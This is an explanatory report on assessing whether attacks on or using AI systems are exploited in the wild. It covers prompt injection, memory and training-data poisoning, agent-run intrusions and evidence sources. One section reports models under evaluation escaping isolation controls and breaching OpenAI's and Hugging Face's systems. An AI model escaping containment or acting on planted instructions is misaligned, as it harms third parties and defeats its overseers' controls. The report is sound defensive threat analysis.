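# Judging whether an AI attack is exploited at scale: methods for threat assessment and prioritisation

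## Why a working attack is not yet a widespread one

Threat assessment, in computer security, means judging which attacks an organisation is likely to face and how much harm they would do. This is particularly hard for attacks that target or use artificial intelligence, because researchers keep publishing new ones that work in tests, while evidence that anyone has used them on a real victim is much scarcer. An analyst therefore often knows that an attack is possible long before knowing whether it happens, and has to decide in the meantime how much money and attention it deserves. Analysts usually make this judgement about an attack class, which is a group of attacks that share a mechanism, regardless of the product or the attacker.

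### The basic vocabulary

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. An AI agent is an LLM with tools that let it open web pages, read email or run code, and it can work through a task in many steps with little supervision.

Both take in their instructions and the material they work on as text, and they do not reliably keep the two apart. Prompt injection exploits that weakness. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile instruction into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in something the system will read later, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that site owners, contributors and adversaries can all plant instructions in a web page.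 *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) notes that an indirect attack may not need any input from the user. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its developer's restrictions, but the term is used loosely, and Google's 2026 post *AI threats in the wild* uses it for direct injection.

Other attacks reach the system before anyone uses it. Training-data poisoning plants false or hostile material in the data a model learns from, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. In a cruder attack, the attacker uploads a malicious model file or software package to a public repository, and it runs the attacker's code on the machine of anyone who loads or installs it.

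The remaining terms come from software security. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use, and a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered public entry for one software vulnerability. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the weakness. A proof of concept is code that a researcher writes to show that an attack works, without a real victim. Exploitation "in the wild" means that someone uses the attack on a real target, outside research and authorised testing. Much of the evidence for it comes from telemetry, the records that security products and online services automatically collect from the systems they monitor.

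### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

*A double-edged bleeding edge*, a taxonomy from the British security company Sophos, divides AI threats into malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI. In the first, the attacker uses an AI system. In the second, the attacker exploits AI products and the trust people place in them.

Sophos grades malicious use by how much of the attack the AI carries out. At the low end, a person has a chatbot write a phishing email or a piece of code and then takes over. In the middle, malware queries a model while the attack is running. At the top, an agent carries out the intrusion and a person only sets the goal. Malicious targeting includes coding agents that install a compromised package, fake versions of AI software, poisoned models, and attacks on the model itself, such as copying it through repeated queries.

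The distinction matters most when someone produces a statistic. Sophos gives the example of a claim that "AI-related incidents" are up 300 per cent, which it calls meaningless if the total mixes a chatbot-written phishing email with a coding agent that brought a backdoored package into a company's live systems. Existing filters may largely handle the phishing email, which is a problem of volume, while the coding agent calls for rules about what software an agent may fetch and run.

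Sophos also applied the scheme to its own cases in *Fake AI, real malware*, which covers the year to June 2026 and draws on the service in which its staff monitor customers' systems for intrusions. Eighty-six cases were tagged as involving AI. A review confirmed 34 of them. Another 25 were false alarms set off by harmless developer tools, and 27 only contained an AI keyword. Analysts had found four more cases by other routes, which brought the total to 38. Sophos classified 35 of those as malicious targeting.

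Even that last number, 35 of 38, is misleading without its sub-categories. Thirty of the 38 cases involved fake AI software, typically a page that imitated the download site of a well-known assistant and led the visitor to install ordinary malware. Those attackers targeted people looking for an AI model and had no need to touch the model itself. It would therefore be almost entirely wrong to read "35 of 38" as evidence that criminals are breaking into AI systems.

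### Who makes the assessment, and for what

Threat-intelligence teams at security companies do much of this work, because they see many victims at once. Sophos (2026) could draw on casework, laboratory analysis and data from over 625,000 customer organisations for its annual report on AI security. AI developers can see what people do with their models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty targets, whereas Sophos confirmed no agent-run intrusion in its own cases. Government agencies also assess threats. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, examined malware that used a language model to generate its commands, and attributed it with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28. Security staff at ordinary organisations mostly rely on other people's reports and their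 own logs.

Several decisions depend on whether an attack is widespread. Developers must decide how much to invest in hardening a product. That expense is ongoing for an attack like indirect prompt injection, which Gavish says is not something one solves and moves on from. Vendors also choose which flaws they will accept reports about. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no reporting channel and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Agencies decide what to warn the public about. Security staff decide what to patch first, and whether an agent with access to company mail may also browse the web.

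Assessments go out of date, sometimes quickly. According to Sophos, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA still listed AI-generated malware among controlled demonstrations in its threat report for 2025. Casework to June 2026 then included an intrusion in which Sophos recovered the malware's source code and a development history showing that a coding agent had contributed to it. Assessments also lose their qualifications as others repeat them. Google searched an archive of public web pages for indirect prompt injections and concluded that attackers were experimenting but had not yet used the published research at scale. Within a week, AI News reported in *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026) that such pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents".

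### Two ways to be wrong

An organisation can spend heavily on an attack that nobody uses, or it can ignore one that attackers are already using.

The response to Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on computer processors that researchers published in 2018, was close to a textbook case of doing too much to defend against an attack. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early, and the attacks recover secret data from the traces those guesses leave. The fixes slowed processors down, by an amount that depended on the machine. PortSwigger's *Chip-level vulnerability issues restricted to high-end workloads* quotes one practitioner who put the loss nearer 30 per cent than 5, and who had seen cloud providers turn the protections off to keep their systems working, while most users noticed little. A year after disclosure, Cyberus Technology's *Bygone,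 forgotten, over?* reported no known real attack that had used either technique.

In 2025 Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, agreed with Intel to drop the Spectre protections from one layer of graphics processor software to gain up to 20 per cent in speed. There were still no known reports of Spectre attacks in the wild, according to Ars Technica's *Ubuntu disables Intel GPU security mitigations, promises 20% performance boost*, and LinuxSecurity knew of no exploits specific to graphics processors. The security writer Bruce Schneier approved of the decision in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025), reasoning that the attacks are hard to get working and that attackers have much easier ways in.

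Canonical's decision relied on the separate Spectre protections that remain in Ubuntu's kernel, the core of the operating system. The absence of known attacks also does not prove that the original effort was wasted. Developers had worked on patches for months before the public heard of the flaws, and those patches may be one reason why attackers turned to other methods. The case supports only the narrower criticism that users of that graphics software lost speed to a second layer of protection against something no one had reported seeing.

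The opposite happened with Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI workloads over many machines. In late 2023 researchers reported five vulnerabilities in it. The developer, Anyscale, fixed four but disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, arguing that Ray belongs inside a controlled network and accepts jobs without a login by design. The CVE programme marks such entries as disputed without taking a side. Many scanning tools skip disputed entries, however, so staff who relied on those tools had no warning. In March 2024 Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that attackers had taken over thousands of Ray servers, some for at least seven months, and were using many to mine cryptocurrency.

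Nearly all of the evidence comes from Oligo, which sells protection against this kind of attack. The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* takes its victim numbers from Oligo, and MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, takes its dates from Oligo too. Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget. The seven months are partly an inference. The earliest mining program Oligo noticed dated from February 2024, but Oligo put the start at September 2023 because the internet address concerned had been accepting connections since then.

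On the other hand, Oligo had job histories from the servers, which recorded the attackers' commands and are about as direct as such evidence gets. In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described new attackers using the same flaw. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first discovery. Some were decoys, and an open server is not necessarily compromised. The scale of exploitation remains uncertain, but it is hard to defend a scanner that did not report the flaw.

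A stricter standard of proof makes an organisation less likely to act on attacks that never spread but more likely to miss those that do, so general caution does not protect against both errors. An organisation that waits for confirmed victims will miss the next case like Ray, while one that acts on every working demonstration will run out of money long before it has dealt with them all.

### What publications measure

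The research literature is a poor guide to what attackers are doing, even though attackers themselves reveal little. A demonstration gets published because it works and is new, which has little to do with whether a criminal would find the attack worth the effort.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. At security venues, the ratio of attack to defence papers was 2.10 to 1. These figures are rough because they depend on what the reviewers chose to cite, and several of the reviews cover a single attack class, which skews the count. Even with exact figures, we could not infer from a surplus of attack papers how many attacks take place.

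According to Zhang, an attack paper often needs only one new failure mode, and the attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. A defence has to work across many models and against attackers who adapt. Zhang's examples include gradient inversion, which reconstructs private training data from the updates that participants exchange when they train a model jointly. It is often strongest when each update comes from a single training example, which is rare in real systems. Each new model or interface also gives researchers something new to break. If the number of researchers doubled next year, the number of demonstrations would probably rise steeply without any change in criminal behaviour, because criminals weigh an attack's cost and return against easier methods.

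Complaints that research neglects realistic attacks predate today's AI agents. The workshop report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found that research concentrated on a few attack types, such as slightly altering inputs to fool a classifier, that may not correspond to plausible real-world attacks. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the six most studied attacks with the practices of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. All six could apply somewhere, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had information that real systems rarely reveal.

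Piao and colleagues compared AI security research with reported incidents. Altered inputs, poisoning and model copying made up over half of the AI security papers in their dataset, which came from four leading security conferences. Model theft and altered inputs accounted for less than 10 per cent of the publicly reported incidents they linked to AI vendors. They warn that the comparison is imprecise. The incidents also came from a public database that journalists, users and researchers fill, so it misses thefts that nobody noticed. Sophos says attacks on the model itself are among the least likely to appear in standard telemetry, because the queries often look like normal activity. Some of the gap between papers and incidents may therefore be due to attacks that happened but never became public.

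Security conferences select for novelty, so they also overlook attacks that use nothing new. Fake AI software made up most of Sophos' confirmed cases, but a conference would not accept a counterfeit download page for a popular chatbot as a discovery. Nor would it accept a Ray server that runs commands for anyone who can reach it. An analyst who ranked threats by the number of papers about them would have put both near the bottom of the list.

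## Defining the claim and the stages from feasible to widespread

Before an analyst looks for evidence that attackers use a technique, someone has to define what counts as using it. News reports rarely make that clear. A typical example is *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. A security manager who saw only the title would not know who the attackers were, whether any attack had worked, or how many cases count as widespread.

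### Turning the headline into a claim

The story came from a Microsoft (2026) post about a form of memory poisoning. Many AI assistants now have a memory, which carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the prompt also told the assistant to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or something similar. An assistant that stores such an instruction may still favour the company weeks later, after the visitor has forgotten about the button.

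To check the headline, an analyst has to pin down the mechanism, the actors, the targets, the event, the population and the period.

Memory poisoning is a broad term. Microsoft lists three routes into an assistant's memory: a link with a pre-filled prompt, an instruction hidden in a document or web page, and a prompt that someone tricks the user into pasting. The trend it reported involved only links. We can infer little from evidence about those links about hidden instructions in documents, which work differently and require different defences.

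Microsoft states that every case involved real companies, not hackers or scammers. This distinction is easily lost, and Apostol (2026) referred simply to "attackers" in *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions*. A company that wants an assistant to recommend its software has a different aim from a thief who wants the user's calendar. Writing about AI memory again in June, Microsoft (2026) illustrated the theft with a scenario it labelled hypothetical, in which a shared document plants an instruction that takes effect days later. The claim therefore has to name the aim as well as the actor.

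The targets were people who use the major assistants, including Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude. What counts as one event is less clear. An analyst could count distinct prompts, pages with a button, clicks, stored memories or changed recommendations, and the totals might differ by orders of magnitude. Microsoft counted 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, but each prompt might have reached anywhere from nobody to thousands of people on a busy site. The OECD entry's summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, wrongly gives the count as "over 50 companies".

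None of these figures counts successful attacks. Microsoft calls the cases attempts and says that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. Microsoft published search queries that its customers can use to find employees who clicked on such links, so clicks can be counted, but a click does not prove that the assistant stored anything.

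The population was the AI-related links that Microsoft reviewed in email traffic over 60 days. The post does not give the total number of links reviewed, so readers cannot calculate what share was hostile. It also gives no figure for an earlier period, although Microsoft calls the trend "growing" and both the OECD entry and Apostol call it a surge.

With those choices made, the headline becomes roughly that, in 60 days of email traffic Microsoft reviewed before 10 February 2026, links from 31 companies carried 50 distinct prompts meant to make AI assistants remember those companies favourably. This claim is less dramatic, but another email provider could repeat the count. It also makes clear that finding out whether the prompts changed any recommendations would require other evidence.

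### ATLAS and the strength of the evidence

Analysts can use existing categories. The best-known set for attacks on AI is in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE bases the catalogue on observations of real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them, so ATLAS may include techniques that no criminal has ever used.

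In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity level to each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines maturity as the level of evidence behind the technique's use and sets out three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has been effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

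Better research can move an attack from feasible to demonstrated by showing it on a more realistic system. The attack becomes realized only when someone other than a researcher carries it out.

The catalogue held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques when MITRE introduced the levels. In 2026 MITRE made maturity a filter in the ATLAS matrix, the table that sorts techniques by the attacker's goal. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the filter helps users prioritise "emerging versus mature threats".

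That is a reasonable use as long as nobody mistakes maturity for frequency. One incident is enough for "realized", the highest level, so a technique that one group tried once, years ago, gets the same label as one that criminals use every day. The label would also stay the same if attackers abandoned the technique, because the definition requires only that someone has used it.

MITRE itself has blurred the distinction between maturity and likelihood. In a February 2026 security review of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that acts on its user's computer, MITRE (2026) proposed to treat maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". The review describes four attacks, all carried out by researchers. In one, researchers put a poisoned add-on in a public registry and exploited flaws there to make it look trustworthy. The add-on recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the attack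 was still a demonstration. MITRE rated the techniques it listed for OpenClaw as demonstrated, except for the compromise of an agent's software supply chain and the theft of data through the agent's own tools, which it rated as realized.

A three-level label doesn't show how often a technique occurs, but MITRE measures frequency in a separate project, the Sightings Ecosystem. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense runs the project, which collects anonymous reports of techniques listed in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. It has analysed over a million security events to find out when and where each technique occurred.

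The top level is also ambiguous, as the ratings of memory poisoning show. The OpenClaw review rated it as demonstrated on 9 February 2026, one day before Microsoft published its report on the 31 companies. In May, PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS entry, still listed it as demonstrated, with no case study attached. But *MITRE ATLAS*, an independent reference page, listed it as confirmed in the wild, based on Microsoft's report.

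The official entry may have lagged, or the copy may have been out of date. But the definition of "realized" requires a threat actor, and Microsoft describes the companies as "legitimate businesses, not threat actors". On a strict reading, the technique would stay at "demonstrated" even if a thousand such companies used it, while a looser reading would have moved it to "realized" after the first. An analyst who quotes an ATLAS level should therefore check what kind of actor it is based on, particularly when marketers are using the technique.

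### Recorded Future and the sophistication of the attacker

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. For malware that uses AI, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future has proposed a five-level model called AIM3. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* defines such malware as malicious or offensive software that depends on generative AI, either in its core development or while it runs. The company wanted to separate real threats from marketing after four announcements of a "first-ever" AI attack between July and November 2025.

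At level 1, experimenting, people build prototypes. At level 2, adopting, attackers use AI for familiar tasks such as writing phishing emails or code. At level 3, optimizing, a model takes part during the attack itself, for example by generating commands on the victim's machine. At level 4, transforming, AI agents plan and carry out several steps while a person stays involved. At level 5, scaling, AI agents manage whole campaigns with no human oversight.

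Recorded Future placed eleven cases on this scale. Three were at level 1, including PromptLock, which was thought to be the first AI-powered ransomware but turned out to be part of an academic project. Three were at level 2. Four were at level 3, including the malware that CERT-UA linked to APT28. Only the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 reached level 4, and Recorded Future calls that placement contested. It found no verified case at level 5, but the cases end in late 2025, so they can't show whether any attack has reached that level since.

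The model measures how much of the work the AI does, not how strong the evidence of use is. Level 1 groups attackers, researchers and academics together, so a criminal's prototype and a university's get the same grade. Level 3 includes HexStrike-AI, an open-source framework for testing a system's defences, although Recorded Future names no victim of it. Level 2 includes a version of Amazon's Q coding extension that contained instructions to delete users' files and cloud systems. Only errors in the code prevented the deletion. The extension is much better evidence that somebody meant harm, but HexStrike-AI ranks higher because its use of AI is more advanced.

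"Scaling" is an unfortunate name for the top level because it suggests large numbers. A single group running one fully automated campaign would qualify, while ten million phishing emails written with a chatbot would stay at level 2. We also can't tell from sophistication how much harm to expect. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a year of Anthropic's investigations into malicious use and found patterns that challenge the habit of judging how dangerous an actor is by technical skill.

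An analyst can use both scales on the same case if they keep the results separate. The malware linked to APT28 is at level 3 for sophistication, and a real actor used it. We cannot tell from those two facts whether anyone else has built something similar.

### Tests for preparation, first use and widespread use

Neither scale has a level for preparation or for widespread use, the stages that most affect a budget. The tests below combine common practice with plain reasoning. No standards body has adopted them, and an analyst may have good reason to set different thresholds.

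| Stage | What the evidence has to show | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration only | The attack works on a realistic system, and no real actor is known to have taken it up | An argument that it ought to work |
| Preparation | A real actor has acquired the means, probed targets or tested the attack | A public tool that anyone could download |
| First use | A real actor has used the attack at least once on a real target without permission | An exercise, or an incident whose mechanism nobody has established |
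| Widespread use | Several unrelated actors have used it on many unrelated victims, and it has recurred | One large campaign, or many alerts about the same event |

Preparation is the easiest stage to claim too early. Almost every published attack comes with code, so if code were enough evidence, almost every demonstration would count as preparation on the day it appeared. The evidence has to connect the attack with somebody who might use it, such as a buyer on a criminal market or an unknown party scanning for vulnerable systems. Preparation may also leave no trace, so an attack can appear to outsiders to go straight from demonstration to first use.

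An attempt counts as first use even if it fails. The hostile instructions in Amazon's extension deleted nothing, but someone had tried to use them on real people's machines. The analyst should record success separately, because when a defence stops every attempt, attackers are still trying and the defence is worth keeping.

Each of the three conditions for widespread use guards against a different mistake. A single determined group can produce many victims, but the problem may end when that group is arrested or loses interest. Several unrelated actors suggest that the attack is worthwhile for more than one kind of attacker. Actors are unrelated if they share no owner, command or infrastructure. They may well share a tool, since popular tools are one way attacks spread. Three unrelated actors is a sensible minimum, because two apparent groups quite often turn out to be one.

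Victims are unrelated if they were not all compromised through the same supplier or the same mistake. The number that counts as "many" depends on the population. Thirty would be a lot of national electricity operators but very few websites, so the analyst should set the threshold before seeing the count.

Recurrence means new victims in separate periods, preferably after defenders have had time to respond. Without this criterion, a brief rush to exploit a flaw before defenders patch it would look like a lasting threat.

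The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed had about thirty targets, but only one group was behind it, so it counts as first use. The attacks on Ray servers come much closer to widespread use. Oligo's evidence of thousands of compromised servers and new attackers in 2025 is enough to meet the criteria for victims and recurrence, but it is still unclear whether the known attackers amount to three unrelated groups.

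### Two kinds of poisoning

Training-data poisoning and memory poisoning are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Poisoned training data may affect everyone who later uses the model, whereas memory poisoning changes only the notes that one user's assistant keeps, not the model.

The stages are hard to apply to attacks on training data because these attacks unfold over a long time. An attacker publishes a hostile page, a developer collects it, a model trains on it, and perhaps a year later the model behaves differently. The attempt occurs when the page is published, but the page may then look like any other that contains false statements. A site full of invented news could be an attempt to influence future models, ordinary propaganda for human readers, or both. An analyst needs some evidence of purpose to count it as an attempt. Counting it as a success also requires linking the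 model's behaviour to the planted material, which usually only the developer could do.

At least one old case comes close to training-data poisoning. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users had deliberately taught it to post abuse. If learning from live conversations counts as training, this was first use, by a loosely organised crowd against one product. For the large models behind current assistants, the public evidence consists mainly of demonstrations, so "demonstration only" is the fairest stage to assign for now. This conclusion is weak, because attackers would design a successful poisoning to go unnoticed.

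Memory poisoning for promotion has gone well beyond first use. The 31 companies Microsoft identified came from more than a dozen industries, so they are unlikely to share one owner. Many may have used the same tools, since Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made products, including a free software package and website plugins, that their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory". If one agency installed the buttons for several clients, there would be fewer independent actors, but probably still at least three.

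The other two conditions are less well supported. The prompts appeared repeatedly within the 60 days, but data from that one period cannot show whether the practice continued after the assistants gained new protections. The number of victims is unknown because Microsoft did not report how many assistants stored an instruction. Microsoft wrote that the scale and variety of the cases suggest that the technique is "already widespread". The evidence supports that claim about businesses' attempts to promote themselves, but not about successful manipulation.

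Memory poisoning to steal data is at an earlier stage. Microsoft's June scenario was hypothetical, although the company said it reflected patterns from real-world research. The OpenClaw attacks in which researchers planted lasting instructions were demonstrations. The promotional cases make the theft more plausible because they show that ordinary companies can deliver such prompts cheaply. But they are not examples of data theft, and counting them under "memory poisoning attacks" in a chart would mislead a company about what to defend against.

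### The Hugging Face incident

Some events do not fit the stages because they have no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models also reached other third parties' systems.

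No person had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models had acted without malicious intent while pursuing the evaluation task. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's own investigation and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The labels vary accordingly. OpenAI (2026) first announced a "security incident during model evaluation". Willison (2026) called it an "accidental attack" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company later concluded that alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) had failed as much as security had.

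The incident was more than a demonstration. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, its systems were live, and its staff had to deal with a real intrusion. The test was authorised only inside OpenAI's isolated environment, and the attack on Hugging Face took place outside it. A company assessing whether an AI agent might break into its network should count this case, because the damage does not depend on anyone's motive.

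The incident is also not evidence that criminals use AI agents in this way, and it doesn't show whether they would find such an attack worthwhile. OpenAI attributed it mainly to a highly capable research model that was available only internally, and the models were running with reduced safeguards, neither of which an ordinary attacker had. ATLAS' top level requires a threat actor, so it would exclude the case unless MITRE counted a model under test as one.

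The stage therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is that malicious actors use autonomous agents to break into companies, the incident is an unplanned demonstration, though a stronger one than any laboratory test because the target was real and its defenders had no warning. If the claim is that AI agents escape from tests and enter other organisations' systems, the incident is a confirmed case. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had earlier exploited flaws and broken out of their test environments, which suggests that the behaviour was not a single accident. However, all of this behaviour came from one developer's models, so the evidence does not show the use by unrelated actors that would make it widespread.

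An analyst who keeps a list of incidents can handle such cases by recording intent separately from the intrusion. Without that column, the list would show the Hugging Face incident and the 2025 espionage campaign as two intrusions by AI agents. A reader would then see a criminal trend, even though only one of the two involved an attacker who meant to break in.

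## Sources of evidence and what each one misses

After deciding what would count as widespread use, an analyst needs records that would show it. Nobody keeps a complete record of attacks that involve AI, so analysts have to piece the evidence together from security products, incident investigations, AI providers, decoys, public lists, criminal forums, surveys and legally required reports. Almost everyone who publishes this evidence has something to sell or a reputation to protect.

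### Telemetry from security products

Endpoint telemetry records the programs, files and connections on a computer, and network telemetry records the traffic between machines. Both cover only organisations that bought the monitoring product. They are good at catching ordinary malware, including malware that criminals distribute as fake AI software, because it has to run on a machine that the product monitors.

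Telemetry is much better at showing malware than at showing how the attacker made it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says that AI assistance is often invisible in telemetry, and concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can directly prove. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network to write malware and test it against security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules. Sophos learned of the agents only because the attacker had left the whole development setup on a device that its analysts could examine. The analysts found no sign of AI in the finished malware, so another victim's telemetry would have shown the malware but not the agents. The attacker later deployed ransomware.

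Malware that queries a model during an attack is easier to spot. The malware linked to APT28 had to contact a hosted model to get its commands, and Sophos calls that outgoing traffic one of the few reliable ways to detect it. Malware that ran a model on the victim's own machine would not produce that traffic. Analysts can also infer the use of AI from how an attack behaves, but with less certainty. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, saw a campaign against hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in PaperCut's print servers became known. GreyNoise judged that the attackers had probably used a language model.

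Attacks on AI assistants can also go unnoticed because they may look like normal work. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant forward a confidential document, for example, the assistant uses permissions it already has. The prompt would reveal the attack, but only if the company kept it, and Sophos still has to advise companies to treat prompts as a security log. A person is also unlikely to review the transfer, because monitoring systems filter out most events. In one two-week period, Sophos' systems reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts.

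Telemetry tends to undercount both AI-assisted attacks and attacks on assistants. Automatic labels overcount, as Sophos found when it reviewed its own tagged cases. Sophos is probably right that the true figure is higher than it can prove, but it sells protection and so benefits from that claim, which nobody can quantify.

### Incident-response cases

Incident responders investigate after an intrusion, often with full access to the victim's systems, so their evidence is usually the most detailed. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. An intruder in a company's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. Mandiant knew about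 the attacker's prompt and the agents' instructions, so it could tell how much of the work the AI had done, whereas telemetry alone would probably have shown only a fast attack.

Incident response cases come from victims who noticed the intrusion and could pay for help, so they overrepresent expensive and conspicuous attacks. In "LLMjacking", for example, attackers break into a company's cloud account and run AI models at its expense. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026), Mandiant handled cases in which the charges passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst reached $1 million. Companies notice bills that large, but an attack that uses $50 a day might never become a case. The average loss in Mandiant's files is therefore probably well above the average across all attacks, and the number of cases understates the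 number of attacks.

Percentages from casework are also easy to misread. Sophos quotes Mandiant's finding that 11 per cent of the intrusions it investigated began with voice phishing and 6 per cent with email phishing. Mail filters stop most phishing emails before they lead to an intrusion, so these figures do not show that criminals phish more often by phone than by email.

Responders benefit from publishing dramatic cases, which advertise their skill. Their clients usually prefer silence, and many cases never appear at all.

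### AI providers' records

An AI provider can see an attacker asking for help, sometimes well before any attack, so its records are some of the best evidence of preparation. However, those records cover only the provider's own users. Published studies, such as Anthropic's study of 832 accounts, are narrower still because they include only users the provider caught. An attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on private hardware leaves no record with any provider.

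Google's Threat Intelligence Group published the latest edition of its regular review, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), on 16 November. The review draws on Mandiant's investigations and Google's own tracking of known groups, as well as what Google knows as the provider of Gemini, so an analyst has to check where each finding comes from.

One finding in the September edition probably came from Gemini's records. A Chinese espionage group used the model to design a framework for automated attacks. Google saw the plans and disabled the group's assets. Help Net Security notes that the activity was limited to attempts to build the framework, so the finding is clear evidence of preparation. Another Chinese group used a tool that let it switch between Claude, Gemini and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If all three companies had banned its accounts, a careless reader could have counted the group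 as three attackers.

The main finding in November came instead from a server that someone had left open to the internet. On it, Google's analysts found a system called exploit_agent, which compared versions of web applications from before and after a security patch, located the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. According to Help Net Security, Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a human in the loop. Two months earlier, it had said that it had not yet observed fully autonomous attacks on real targets. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) is a fair summary of Google's claim, but the evidence comes from one operator's server. A comment in the system's configuration file called it a pilot. The server also held stolen data and scripts for other kinds of attack,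 so the data alone does not prove that the agent broke into anything by itself. At most, this is evidence of first use, and Google might have missed it if the operator had been more careful.

The less dramatic findings are better evidence that AI-run attacks are spreading. Google saw several groups, some after money and others probably spying for China, use open-source agents built to test a system's defences. In November the FBI warned that attackers had used one of these agents, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. IT-Administrator reports that someone used a modified version of another, PentAGI, to scan many organisations in Asia between late August and early October. There seem to be several unrelated attackers, and the activity has lasted for months. The number of victims is less clear, since a scan is only an attempt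 to find a way in. Google also says that these tools give up stealth for speed, so its count may miss quieter ones.

Even a provider can't reliably infer the number of people from its own count of accounts. Google found underground shops, which it calls LLM mixers, that route customers' requests through a pool of stolen accounts. A banned account may belong to a victim, and dozens of criminals may have used it.

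Google gains from describing a large threat that it can detect. Its short announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), presents the findings together with a Gemini-based defence product. But no provider wants its model to look like the criminals' favourite, which is a reason to publish cases that end with a ban. The general language in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is hard to use as evidence either for or against widespread exploitation. The May edition described a shift towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models by attackers, while the September edition described "a gradual maturation of tradecraft". In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, makes the assumption in the title, which is reasonable for planning but should not be entered in a table as 100 per cent.

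Summaries of the tracker can also leave out important figures. Help Net Security reported that exploits for previously unknown flaws jumped to 22 in August 2026, from an average of 8 a month in 2025. IT-Administrator also gives the 2026 average of 11 a month, which makes August look more like one exceptional month.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy system put online to attract attacks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so almost all the traffic it receives is suspicious. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploited vulnerabilities, runs decoys it calls canaries, which are real vulnerable machines, whereas many honeypots only imitate a vulnerable program. The data it collects include the source address and country, the CVE and the code the attacker sent (VulnCheck, 2025).

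In 2026 the company set up canaries running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity reported in *Same Target, Different Playbooks* that the canaries received more than 15,000 successful attempts through three vulnerabilities. They followed two of the intruders in detail. One stole credentials, and the other mined cryptocurrency, switched off the machine's audit log and then started looking for further targets.

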